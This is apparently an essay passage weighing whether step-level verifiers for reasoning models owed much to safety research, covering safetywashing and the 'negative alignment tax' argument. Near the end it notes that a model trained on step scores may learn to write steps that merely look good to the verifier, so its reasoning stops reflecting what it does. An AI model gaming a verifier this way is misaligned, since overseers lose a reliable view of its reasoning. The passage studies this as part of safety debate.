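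It is unclear how much these verifiers owe to safety research. OpenAI's "Let's Verify Step by Step" gives both accuracy and safety as reasons for the work and doesn't indicate whether either would have been enough alone. Three of its researchers had already built a verifier to raise accuracy, and step labels were a natural next thing to try. Step-level verifiers may also have had little effect on the most capable models, since published research now relies mainly on rewards for correct final answers to train models to reason.

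A related criticism is *safetywashing*, which means presenting gains in capability as progress on safety. It partly applies to OpenAI's paper, which measured only accuracy but drew a conclusion about alignment. However, Ought had published the safety argument a year earlier, and Uesato and Kumar had worked on tampering since at least 2020, so OpenAI did not invent the argument afterwards as an excuse. OpenAI also said openly that better performance was part of the case for adoption. It would be fairer to say that the paper gave strong evidence of better performance but only an argument for greater safety.

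One defense of the safety researchers is that step scoring would have been developed without them. Earlier work supports this. DIVERSE trained a verifier on step labels to raise accuracy before either large paper appeared, and Monte Carlo tree search used the idea behind rollout labels long before Ought's essay.

Math-Shepherd and MiPS were developed independently, but this doesn't show that anyone would have found process reward models worth improving without DeepMind's and OpenAI's papers. Both teams cite those papers and wanted to avoid the cost of the human labels used in them. Their separate choice of rollout labels suggests that the idea was an obvious next step by late 2023, once those papers existed.

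DIVERSE also does not settle the timing, because it did not use step labels from paid annotators. A company interested only in accuracy might have paid for such labels in 2023 or two years later, or might have gone straight to rollouts. The dates and citations are consistent with a speed-up of several years or none.

*The case for a negative alignment tax* offers a different defence, arguing that a method that improves both safety and performance is better than one that improves safety alone. It argues that competition to build more capable AI is too strong to stop, so companies will most reliably adopt a safety method if they would fall behind without it. Its authors had surveyed more than 100 alignment researchers, and about 70% disagreed that alignment research should be avoided if it might also advance capabilities.

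Their main example of process supervision is OpenAI's o1. They call it the strongest evidence so far that rewarding each step improves both capabilities and alignment, and note that on one difficult test, o1 was about four times as good at resisting attempts to get harmful answers. But they give no evidence that OpenAI rewarded o1's individual steps, and it isn't publicly known whether it did.

A reply to the essay raises the more general problem that a safety method can make AI more useful without making safe AI any easier to build than dangerous AI. If process supervision helps everyone's models reason better, the developers of dangerous systems benefit too. The authors accept this but say they welcome only methods powerful enough to make safe systems the more likely result. Nobody has shown that step-level verifiers for mathematics are such a method.

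There is also a safety argument against rewarding steps. A model trained on step scores may learn to write steps that only look good to the verifier, as Agrawal and colleagues' policy did. Its written reasoning would then be a less reliable guide to what it is doing. Someone who worries more about this risk than about tampering might prefer to reward only the answer.

The negative alignment tax also proved a fragile reason to adopt process supervision. OpenAI had expected developers to choose it because it performed better. When DeepSeek and others got strong results by rewarding final answers, the same reasoning favoured outcome supervision in mathematics. Stuhlmüller and Byun had warned about this kind of pressure in 2022.
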